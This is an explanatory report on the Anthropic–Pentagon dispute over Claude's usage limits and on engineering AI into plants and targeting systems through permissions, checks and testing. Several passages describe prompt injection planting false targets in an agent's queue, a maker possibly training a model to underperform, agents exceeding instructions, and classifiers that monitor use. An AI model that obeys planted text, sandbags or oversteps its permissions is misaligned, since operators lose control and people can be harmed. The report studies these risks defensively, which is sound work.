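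The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges divided 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised. This fear makes most sense for future versions of Claude, since Anthropic has no access to a model once it is in service.

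On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* page. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

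For now the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk. A supplier that insists on a restriction now risks exclusion from defence work as well as the loss of one sale.

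### Who should decide the uses

The case for "any lawful use" is that the government is accountable for how it wages war. Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a use of AI, and courts can review an unlawful order. A company that forbids a lawful use makes a military choice without any of those checks. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief for the government, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

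In practice, a supplier usually cannot see the classified facts behind an operation, and an officer under attack cannot wait while the supplier's lawyers decide what "autonomous" means. If four suppliers each had their own list, staff would have to remember which uses were allowed for each model. The exception procedure Michael described, which involves phoning the company, would be unworkable in a targeting cell. Officials also cannot confirm by inspecting a model that its maker has not trained it to underperform, so they have to rely partly on the maker's good faith.

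Anthropic's case was partly about engineering. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic judged that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A weapon's legality doesn't settle whether it is reliable, because it could pass the Pentagon's legal review while its model still misidentified some buses as launchers.

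Anthropic defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US agencies may lawfully buy large amounts of personal data from brokers. If AI then analyses it all, the result may amount to mass surveillance that no statute forbids. On Anthropic's view, a company may decline to take part in an activity that is legal only because legislators have not yet considered it. Anthropic also denied seeking a veto. It had named the two uses in advance, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

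The reliability dispute was easier to resolve than the legal one. The two sides could have agreed on a test and a pass mark for autonomous targeting, and dropped the restriction if Claude passed. No test can show whether surveillance law is adequate. If they disagree about the law, the supplier can decline the sale and the government can buy elsewhere, while Congress decides whether to change it. Either side can withdraw easily before a model is in use, but by February 2026 Claude was already part of classified systems that supported operations, so neither could withdraw without disruption.

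### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The published wording permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to the existing rules, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can also change its own policy, whereas Anthropic's restriction would have applied regardless of what the Pentagon decided.

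OpenAI soon obtained firmer language on surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early March that an amendment prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. The amendment covers Jain's example, but because it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance, it does not address Anthropic's worry about a model that gathers more than its user intended.

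OpenAI's terms were more loosely worded than Anthropic's, but it appears to have kept more technical control. It planned to run and update classifiers, which are smaller models that check how people use the main one, so that it could verify compliance itself. Anthropic's Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that scored prompts for risk. Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything, so the company had no means of enforcing its terms.

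Files obtained by The Intercept (2026) show that the Pentagon also wanted a custom OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". A low refusal rate helps an analyst whose legitimate question about explosives would otherwise go unanswered. But refusals can also stop mistakes, so a buyer should set a low rate only for specified tasks.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, addressed the fear in Michael's memo. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the requirement concerns capability, a supplier's promise never to use a remote off switch would probably not be enough.

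Claude Gov seems to have met most of this standard already, since Anthropic could neither alter nor shut down a deployed model, so the clause would not have prevented the dispute. The clause may suit OpenAI's arrangement less well. If the company's classifiers can block a request, it has some power to prevent use, and it would need the government's approval for any update that materially changed the system.

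Under the memorandum, suppliers can still decline to sell, decide how to train a model before delivery, and choose which later versions to offer. The memorandum does not contain the words "any lawful use". That requirement comes from Hegseth's order, which binds the Pentagon but not, for example, the CIA. An intelligence agency outside the Pentagon could presumably still accept a usage policy, unless officials decided that the supplier's right to end the contract counted as a capability to prevent use.

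NSPM-11 also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too, so a model supplier cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no breach. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

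The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern of conduct. One refusal during negotiations should not qualify, given the word "repeatedly", but a supplier that asks for the same restriction in every contract might. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, which may make it clearer to suppliers what qualifies.

### The risk of depending on one model

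The break exposed the Pentagon's reliance on one model, which would have been a problem even without the dispute. "The Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", Michael told reporters in September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He called this a mistake, because the military would have suffered in the same way if its only supplier had fallen behind its competitors. A bankruptcy or a serious security flaw could have a similar effect.

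Replacing Claude took about seven months. A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave the department's components 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said the move was about 90 per cent complete on classified systems and that he expected it to finish by the end of the month. 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Throughout the transition, the Pentagon still needed service from a company it had officially labelled a threat.

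MSS was quicker to change. Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". This may be because a single integrator, Palantir, controlled the connections in MSS, whereas other uses of Claude were scattered across programmes.

Officials and contractors described the result favourably. Michael said that MSS users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the replacement had no operational impact. Both men had an interest in a smooth transition. Neither gave error rates for the old and new models on the same task, and analysts may well prefer a faster model even if its summaries leave out more.

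NSPM-11 now directs agencies to update their procurement so they can quickly bring in models from multiple suppliers. A second contract helps only if engineers have already connected the other model and staff know how to use it. The buyer has to pay for this work and test both models. A good exit clause may be enough for a function that people can do by hand for a week, but a function that supports current operations needs a substitute ready before anything goes wrong.

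### Buying AI for a power plant

An industrial buyer may not know that it is buying an AI model. For example, the maker of a power station's boiler controller may have put a predictive model inside it, or may add one in a later update. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise plant owners to demand that suppliers be transparent about embedded AI and let owners switch it off.

The Pentagon and a plant owner both want the buyer to control whether a model runs. The Pentagon worries that the supplier will turn the model off, while the plant owner worries about being unable to do so. If the boiler model starts proposing bad oxygen settings, the operator should be able to disable it and continue with the ordinary controls. The contract should say that disabling the model does not void the equipment's warranty, or the owner will have a reason to leave a doubtful model running.

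Buyers also differ in bargaining power. The Pentagon could threaten a supplier with exclusion from a whole market, but a small water company cannot dictate terms to a multinational equipment maker. Its best chance of getting the terms it needs is to put them in the tender, while suppliers are still competing, or to buy jointly with other utilities.

### A contract checklist

| Clause | What it should require | Failure it prevents |
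|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The supplier names every model in the product, its version, its maker and where it runs | The owner operates a model without knowing it |
| Permitted uses | Both sides define any excluded uses in words that staff can apply without calling the supplier | An argument over wording delays an operation |
| Reliability limits | The supplier identifies uses for which the model is unreliable, and a test that would lift each limit | The buyer assumes that a lawful use is a safe one |
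| Refusals | The model answers an agreed share of test requests for each permitted task | The model refuses legitimate work when staff need it |
| Changes | The buyer approves each new version, setting or filter before it takes effect | The model behaves differently from the one the buyer tested |
| Disablement | The buyer can switch the model off, and the supplier cannot do so alone | A supplier stops the model mid-operation, or an operator cannot stop a faulty one |
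| Evidence | The supplier hands over test results and known failures, and reports new ones promptly | The buyer discovers in service a fault that the supplier already knew about |
| Subcontractors | The main contractor passes these terms on and discloses any it has accepted from the model's maker | The buyer meets a restriction that it never saw |
| Disputes | Named officials meet within a fixed time, and service continues meanwhile | A disagreement over terms interrupts the work |
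| Substitution | Engineers can connect another supplier's model without rebuilding the system | One supplier's departure stops the function |
| Exit | The supplier supports a transition of fixed length and returns the buyer's data, prompts and test sets | The buyer must keep a supplier it distrusts or lose the capability |

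## Connecting the model to the system and limiting what it can do

A contract can give an owner the right to switch a model off, and a policy can require a person to approve every strike, but engineers have to build these rules into the system when they connect the model. They decide what the model can read, what it can change, and what controls sit between its output and the equipment.

### Six layers from data to machinery

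Most embedded AI components sit in a chain of six layers:

1. Data access settings determine which sensors and databases the model can read. The boiler model needs fuel flow and steam pressure, but it has no use for the plant's network diagrams, which would help an attacker.
2. The model turns the data into an output, such as a label, a ranking or a proposed setting.
3. Checks compare the output with rules, limits or a simulation, and can block it.
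4. Write permissions determine what the output can change. Some components can only put a number on a screen, while others can alter a setting or send a message to another system.
5. A person with the right authority approves or refuses the action, if the design includes this step.
6. The machinery carries out the order. It may be a control system that moves a fan or a fire-control computer that directs a missile, and it may have protections of its own.

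The worst possible outcome depends more on the permissions in the fourth layer than on the quality of the model. Suppose the boiler model proposes a steam pressure every five minutes and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. It makes 288 proposals a day, so about two a week are wrong. If the model can only display its proposals, a bad one puts a wrong number on a screen. If it can write any pressure within a fixed range, the worst case is the most harmful pressure in that range at the worst moment. If it can also open valves and change the shutdown limits, the worst case is an explosion. A model that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would make one bad proposal every five weeks, but each could do just as much damage.

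A model with read-only access can still cause harm, because a person may act on what it displays. Narrow permissions limit the damage from an error only if a person or another system can catch it later in the process.

Some designs have no safety check between the language model and the machine's controller. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) describes one such design, another team's interface in which a model changes values on a spray-coating machine. That team noted that a check could be added.

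### What a check can catch

A check on the model's output needs data on the equipment's current state. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when nobody is near the machine, but dangerous when someone has just broken the light beam that guards it. Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in the other, and asked four small open models to allow or deny each command. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the safe cases from the unsafe ones, even when the researchers supplied the safety rules. When the researchers added the machine's state, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none.

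A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 right, but this was not an independent test because the same rules had defined the correct answers. The result still supports using ordinary code with live plant data to enforce any limit that engineers can write down. Even a good filter cannot enforce these limits if it reads only the text of a command.

The limits also have to cover more than technical correctness. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial AI advice, separates whether an answer is correct from whether the plant's procedures, authority levels and current state permit the action. A model could correctly diagnose a failing pump but propose a step the operator on shift has no authority to take.

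*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several kinds of check on a simulated chemical plant. A language-model agent responded to faults by changing control targets within fixed ranges, changing the feed rate, starting standby pumps or requesting auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. It could not write directly to valves or alter the shutdown limits, and 11 independent interlocks could override any of its requests. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop with an agent. The first two columns are for the same model under two decision procedures.

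| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, event-driven | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Same model reviews the proposal | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

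No check was best for every model. Asking a model to review its own proposal looks like the weakest option, since it worsened results in two columns and improved them in only one, perhaps because the model makes the same mistakes in both roles. Differences of one or two stops mean little, because the researchers ran each combination only once. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

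The simulation check used an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent was deciding. A real plant would offer neither advantage. With this check, Mistral 7B took almost seven minutes per decision on average. In the fastest scenario, the plant shut down about seven minutes after the fault, so in real time the answer could have come too late.

A value within the permitted range can also be wrong. In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and an agent whose commands were checked only for validity lowered the drum's target level. The controls responded by drawing off more liquid, and the plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run. Without the agent, it would have lasted about 46 minutes.

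A series of actions can also cause harm even when each one is acceptable on its own. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let models supervise another simulated chemical plant using only approved settings, ready-made control functions and audited procedures. Every proposal was subject to fixed limits, and a six-hour simulation checked most of them. Three of the 156 runs still ended in an emergency shutdown. In one, the ordinary controls would have handled the disturbance, but the model made five changes that each passed the check and together drained a vessel. An owner therefore needs to limit sequences of actions as well as single ones, for example by setting a maximum total change per shift.

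### Where AI belongs in a plant network

Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0 and local controllers at level 1. The screens and software for supervising one process are at level 2, and site-wide systems, such as the archive of past measurements, are at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Engineers separate the levels to stop a fault or an intruder in an office computer from reaching the valves.

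The main guidance on fitting AI into this structure is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies and published on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff will need.
- Consider AI use in the OT domain, which includes asking whether the plant needs AI at all, protecting its data and questioning suppliers.
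- Establish governance and assurance frameworks, with clear roles and with testing away from the live plant.
- Embed oversight and fail-safe practices, so that people can monitor the AI and the plant can run without it.

Owners have reason to ask whether they need AI. In Alhazmi's main benchmark, conventional advanced control avoided every shutdown without a language model and made more product, averaging 1,123 cubic metres per run against 1,058 for the best language model. Engineers had tuned those controls for that plant, which makes the comparison demanding for the language models, but many real plants also have well-tuned controls.

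In December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can fabricate plausible answers. Under this advice, a language model could summarise maintenance records but not decide whether the burners may keep running. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the argument about fabrication. Stronger reasons are that a language model can respond differently to the same input and that engineers cannot inspect its reasoning as they would a logic diagram.

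The agencies also advise owners to push data out of the plant instead of letting an AI system connect to the plant to collect it. The plant sends copies of its measurements to a server outside the OT network, ideally over a one-way link, and the server has no standing connection back. An attacker who takes over the model can then corrupt its advice but cannot use it to reach the controllers. The data still needs protection once it leaves, because it can reveal how the plant works.

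This design enforces a human role as well as security. If the boiler model runs on an outside server and data flows only out of the plant, the model cannot change a setting, so an operator has to read its proposal and enter the number. An owner who wants the model to write settings itself must either host it inside the plant network or open a path into that network. Either way, the owner loses the protection of the one-way link and depends on permissions and checks. Where AI updates control logic, CISA and its partners suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger a human decision.

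Every AI-enabled process also needs a fallback mode, a way to continue the work when the AI component is off or not trusted. The agencies recommend returning to conventional automation or manual operation when set thresholds are reached. They also want safety procedures to cover the new ways a plant with AI can fail. The boiler's ordinary controls should hold the last accepted pressure if the model stops sending proposals, because a controller that waited for the next one would let a software crash disrupt the plant.

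### Why the safety system stays separate

The safety instrumented system still works when all the other layers have failed, provided that it shares as little as possible with them. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* gives the example of a tank that the control system fills using a level sensor and a valve. To prevent an overflow, engineers add a separate level sensor, logic solver (the computer that decides when to act) and shutoff valve. If the first sensor sticks at "half full", the second still detects the rising liquid.

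IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires attention to the separation between the control system and the safety system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists five reasons for it. Separation stops one fault from disabling both systems, lets engineers change the control system freely, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects the safety system from attackers, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

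These reasons apply even more strongly to AI. Suppliers update models often, and each update to a model inside the safety system would mean repeating the safety assessment. The owner also sets a numerical limit on how often the safety system may fail, and it is much harder to show that a learned model stays within that limit than to show that a simple rule does, such as one that shuts off the burners at 120 bar.

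Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. At one extreme, the two systems have separate networks, computers and engineering tools, often from different suppliers. Some plants add a simple data link between them, and others put both on a common network. At the other extreme, the control and safety functions run in the same logic solver. The 61508 Association reported in 2017 that shared networks were increasingly common and shared logic solvers still rare. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) notes that an oil and gas consortium evaluated the security of integrated designs because suppliers were combining the two systems so quickly. An owner adding AI should find out which arrangement the plant has, because a model with write access on a shared network may be closer to the safety system than the plant's diagrams show.

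A model can still help with safety from outside this boundary. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A conventional logic solver handles the emergency shutdown independently, so a fault in the AI cannot prevent the shutdown. But a wrong prediction could mislead an operator about where the gas is.

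Safety systems protect only against hazards that their designers foresaw, and they rely on equipment that can break. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, an interlock could signal a gas vent to open fully while a fault in the vent kept it mostly shut.

### A proposal of 118 bar

Suppose the boiler is running at 100 bar and the model proposes a pressure setting of 118 bar. The boiler's control software accepts settings from 80 to 110 bar. The safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, shuts down the burners at 120 bar.

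The trip alone would not block this proposal, because 118 bar is below 120. But pressure often overshoots a new setting before it settles. The step from 100 to 118 is 18 bar, so an overshoot of just over 11 per cent of the step would reach 120 and shut the boiler down. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, overshoots ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. A step from 100 to 110 with a 20 per cent overshoot would peak at 112, 8 bar below the trip. The permitted range is set well below the trip to leave this margin.

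The software could reject the proposal and stay at 100 bar. This is predictable, but if the turbine needs more steam pressure, the plant loses output that a setting of 108 bar would have provided. A silent rejection also hides a warning, because a proposal of 118 bar may mean the model is working from bad data.

Clamping replaces the proposal with the nearest permitted value, so it would set the pressure to 110. The plant would get some of the increase without the operator having to act, but the model never proposed 110 and nobody has judged whether it is sensible. Suppose the control system's pressure sensor reads 12 bar too low, and the model proposes a higher pressure because of that reading when the true pressure is already 112. Clamping would raise the reading to 110 and the true pressure towards 122, so the boiler would trip. Rejecting the proposal would leave the true pressure at 112.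 Clamping also makes the fault harder to notice, since 110 looks like a normal setting.

The third option is to ask the operator, who may know that the sensor has been unreliable all week. This fails if the operator is busy with other alarms or accepts the proposal because the model is usually right. It also fails if the screen lets the operator accept 118, which bypasses the limit. The operator should be able to choose any value from 80 to 110, and only the plant's engineers should be able to change that range, through their normal procedure.

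The best default is probably to reject the proposal, hold 100 bar and tell the operator why. Repeated rejections should switch the boiler to its fallback mode. Clamping is reasonable for a trivial excess, such as 110.2 bar, where rounding is the likely cause. If the owner chooses badly, the trip at 120 bar will usually limit the harm to an expensive shutdown.

### From detection to order in the Maven Smart System

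The Maven Smart System lets a user identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out in one interface. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said in March 2026 that this had once taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* credits the platform with "rapid sensor-to-shooter engagements through a fully digital workflow".

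Moving detections by hand was slow and introduced copying errors. But each person who retyped a location had a chance to notice that it was in the middle of a town. When engineers remove these manual steps, they need to decide which of the accidental checks to replace with deliberate ones.

Writing in the defence publication Janes in 2026, Rozouvan understood from Palantir representatives that a customer can automate parts of the company's platform until a person approves a target and the software makes every other connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, said that a human remained in the loop but that the platform could adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. Some European forces were apparently further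 ahead than others in automating these connections. This is largely the supplier's account of its product and does not show how any force has configured it in combat.

In such a design, approval may be the only point at which anyone can stop a mistake, so much depends on what the approver sees and how long they have. A targeting cell also has no close equivalent to the trip at 120 bar, because a second sensor can measure pressure but no instrument can measure whether a building is a lawful target. Software could usefully block strikes on a list of protected sites, but the list would depend on the same kind of records that reportedly led US forces to strike a school in Iran.

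Approval can also be a configuration setting. According to Palantir's *Tools*, a customer can let an AI agent on the company's platform carry out an action automatically or only after a user confirms it. In the manual mode, the agent fills in the details and the user checks them, according to a reply to AryanThadani02's question on the company's user forum, *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* These pages describe Palantir's general product, and the settings in MSS are not public. If MSS works in the same way, changing one setting could let the agent act without a person's approval. The authority to make that change should therefore rest with whoever approved the function, not with the team that administers the software.

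### Roles, replacement models and agents

Permissions apply to people as well as software. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023) describes access controls based on a user's role, the classification of the data and other attributes. An imagery analyst, for example, sees the target columns "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval" but not the later stages. This helps keep the person who confirms a label separate from the one who orders a strike. The separation disappears if a short-staffed unit gives both roles to one account, so someone should review the list of roles whenever the unit reorganises.

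If the limits are set outside the model, the owner can switch to a new model and the same limits apply. Palantir offers customers a catalogue of language models and says its software works with any of them, although CSIS notes that classified networks severely restrict the choice.

A replacement model can use the same connections and still behave differently. In Alhazmi's study, every model had the same instructions, permissions and checks. Across 15 runs in which the right decision was to do nothing, one configuration intervened in 7 and two others in 12. A new model therefore needs its own tests before it replaces the old one, even if the permissions do not change.

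Agents make permissions harder to set. An agent is software that lets a model choose its own steps and call tools, such as a database search or a function that updates a record. MSS includes Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants with tools of this kind, and Maven Logic, which lets staff build functions on language models without writing code. Engineers can list a single-purpose model's possible outputs in advance, but an agent with ten tools can combine them in an order that nobody considered. The combination may be impermissible even if each call is allowed on its own.

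An agent that reads documents is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. If the agent can only search, the damage is probably a misleading answer, but if it can also nominate targets, a sentence planted in a captured file could add a false target to the queue. In 2026, AI developers and government testers also reported incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions without an attacker's involvement.

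Palantir's documentation describes several useful limits on its agents. *Scoped permissions* describes a feature, still in testing, that gives an agent its own restricted credentials for calling tools. According to *Security and governance*, the company's software-development agent can read without asking but needs approval every time it executes an action on the platform's data. Users can approve some other tools in advance for a whole session. Advance approval is convenient for a programmer editing files, but in a targeting cell it would mean approving actions that nobody has seen yet.

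An agent that acts for a user should have fewer permissions than that user. An officer may have the authority to order a strike, but the officer's AI assistant only needs to read detections and draft a ranking. If its credentials do not give it access to the function that sends orders, neither a planted instruction nor a misunderstanding can make it send one.

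## Testing the component and authorising its use

Permissions limit the damage a wrong output can do, but the owner still has to find out how often outputs will be wrong. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is meant to establish this. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose. A detector that marks every vehicle in an image may pass verification but be of little use to an analyst who needs to know which ones carry missiles.

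The work has six steps:

1. State the intended use and the operating envelope, meaning the conditions and output limits within which people may use the component.
2. Choose measures that reflect the consequences of each kind of error.
3. Test the component by itself.
4. Test it with the people who will use it.
5. Test it under attack and with degraded data.
6. Have a named official accept the remaining risk in writing.

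### Defining the use and choosing the measures

The launcher detector's intended use might be to mark possible launchers in clear daylight images of open desert, for an analyst to check. This excludes snow, towns, radar images and use without an analyst's check. The boiler model's envelope might be one type of fuel, loads from 60 to 100 per cent of full output, working sensors, and proposed pressures between 80 and 110 bar.

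The White House memorandum NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", so a claim of reliability means little unless it states the conditions. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. Testers therefore also have to test the component outside those conditions, to learn whether it degrades gradually or fails suddenly.

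Choosing measures is harder, because a component can do what it was designed to do and still contribute to a disaster. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

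In an object-detection test, the software would have scored a success, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the error was in what people inferred from the vehicle. A targeting cell therefore needs measures of its final decisions, such as how often it approves a target that is not what the staff believed it to be. For the boiler, useful measures include fuel saved, carbon monoxide produced and extra shutdowns.

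### When most of a good detector's flags are wrong

Suppose a set of images contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects. It produces 95 true detections and 198 false ones, so only about a third of its 293 flags are right.

The share of flags that are right depends on three numbers: the prevalence *p* (how common launchers are), the detection rate *s*, and the false-positive rate *f*. It equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Changing only the prevalence gives very different results:

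| Launchers among 10,000 objects | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% | 250 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% | 50 |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 9.5 on average | about 200 | 5% | 0.5 on average |

A supplier that tests the detector on an even mix of launchers and other objects can truthfully report that 98 per cent of its flags are right. In a desert where one object in 100 is a launcher, two in three of the same detector's flags will be wrong. The proportion of launchers can also change during a campaign. If the force destroys 90 per cent of the launchers, the share of correct flags drops from about a third to about a twentieth, even though the model has not changed.

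Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, the detector classifies 98 per cent of objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. In their guidance, CISA and its partners ask plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, which matters just as much for a model that predicts rare pump failures.

To make nine flags in ten correct at this prevalence, developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. They can get part of the way by raising the detector's threshold for flagging, but it will then miss more launchers, which may fire. An analyst can reject a false flag in a minute, but may instead accept it. Testers should report both error rates at several thresholds and let the commander choose which threshold to use.

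### Testing with users, bad data and an opponent

The result also depends on the analysts' performance, which a test of the model alone does not measure. If they keep every true flag and reject nine in ten of the false ones, about 95 launchers and 20 other objects go forward, so 83 per cent of the cell's candidates are launchers. If hurried analysts reject only half of the false flags, the figure falls to 49 per cent.

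In a fair comparison, testers give one group of analysts the images alone and another group the same images with the detector's flags. They record how many launchers each group finds, how many false targets it passes on and how long it takes. The images should include launchers that the detector misses, so that testers can see whether analysts still search the unflagged areas.

For weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a system works against "adaptive adversaries". A fixed set of decoy images does not adapt, so the opposing team should see how the detector responded to its first decoys and then build better ones. Testers should also cut off one data feed, delay another and supply a map that is a year out of date.

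In a plant, testers can freeze a pressure sensor at its last reading and check whether the model detects the fault. CISA and its partners advise owners to test first on infrastructure designed for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, including "hardware in the loop", where real controllers run a simulated process. The AI system should go into the live plant for more tests only after these stages.

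Tests also have to cover changes between modes, because a system might work perfectly in each mode when tested separately and still fail when it switches. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes a trial in which an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode. It turned towards the towing boat's captain, who ended up in the water. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures.

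### Safety integrity levels and the number of trials

Industry uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how dependable a protective function must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines these levels. Engineers choose one according to how much the function has to reduce the risk. For functions that act only occasionally, such as a burner trip, the level limits the chance of failure when needed. For functions that work often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

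The failure rate set for each level determines how many failure-free trials are needed to demonstrate it. If a component fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

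| Level | Maximum chance of failure on demand | Clean trials needed | Clean running time needed for a continuous function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

The 3,000 trials must be independent and represent real use, and 3,000 video frames of the same truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A simulator can generate any number of cases, but they include only the hazards its designers thought of. A new version of the model also needs new trials, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

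Engineers normally don't rely on trial counts alone to reach the higher safety integrity levels. For hardware, they use known failure rates and add redundancy. Two independent valves that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail about once in 10,000 demands. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods, such as tracing each requirement to the code and its tests, and the methods get stricter at higher levels.

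Both approaches suit learned models poorly. Two models trained on similar images tend to make mistakes on the same ones, so multiplying their error rates underestimates how often both will be wrong. No line of code in a learned model describes what a launcher looks like, so there is nothing to trace the requirement to.

### AI guidance and safety cases

The main international guidance on this problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. It classifies an AI component by how close it is to the safety function, from making the safety decision to having no influence on it. Another criterion is whether engineers can verify the technology with existing methods. They can for some simple models, but for others nobody can yet name a sufficient set of methods. The report's guidance is not binding, and ISO and IEC have since worked on a fuller specification, TS 22440.

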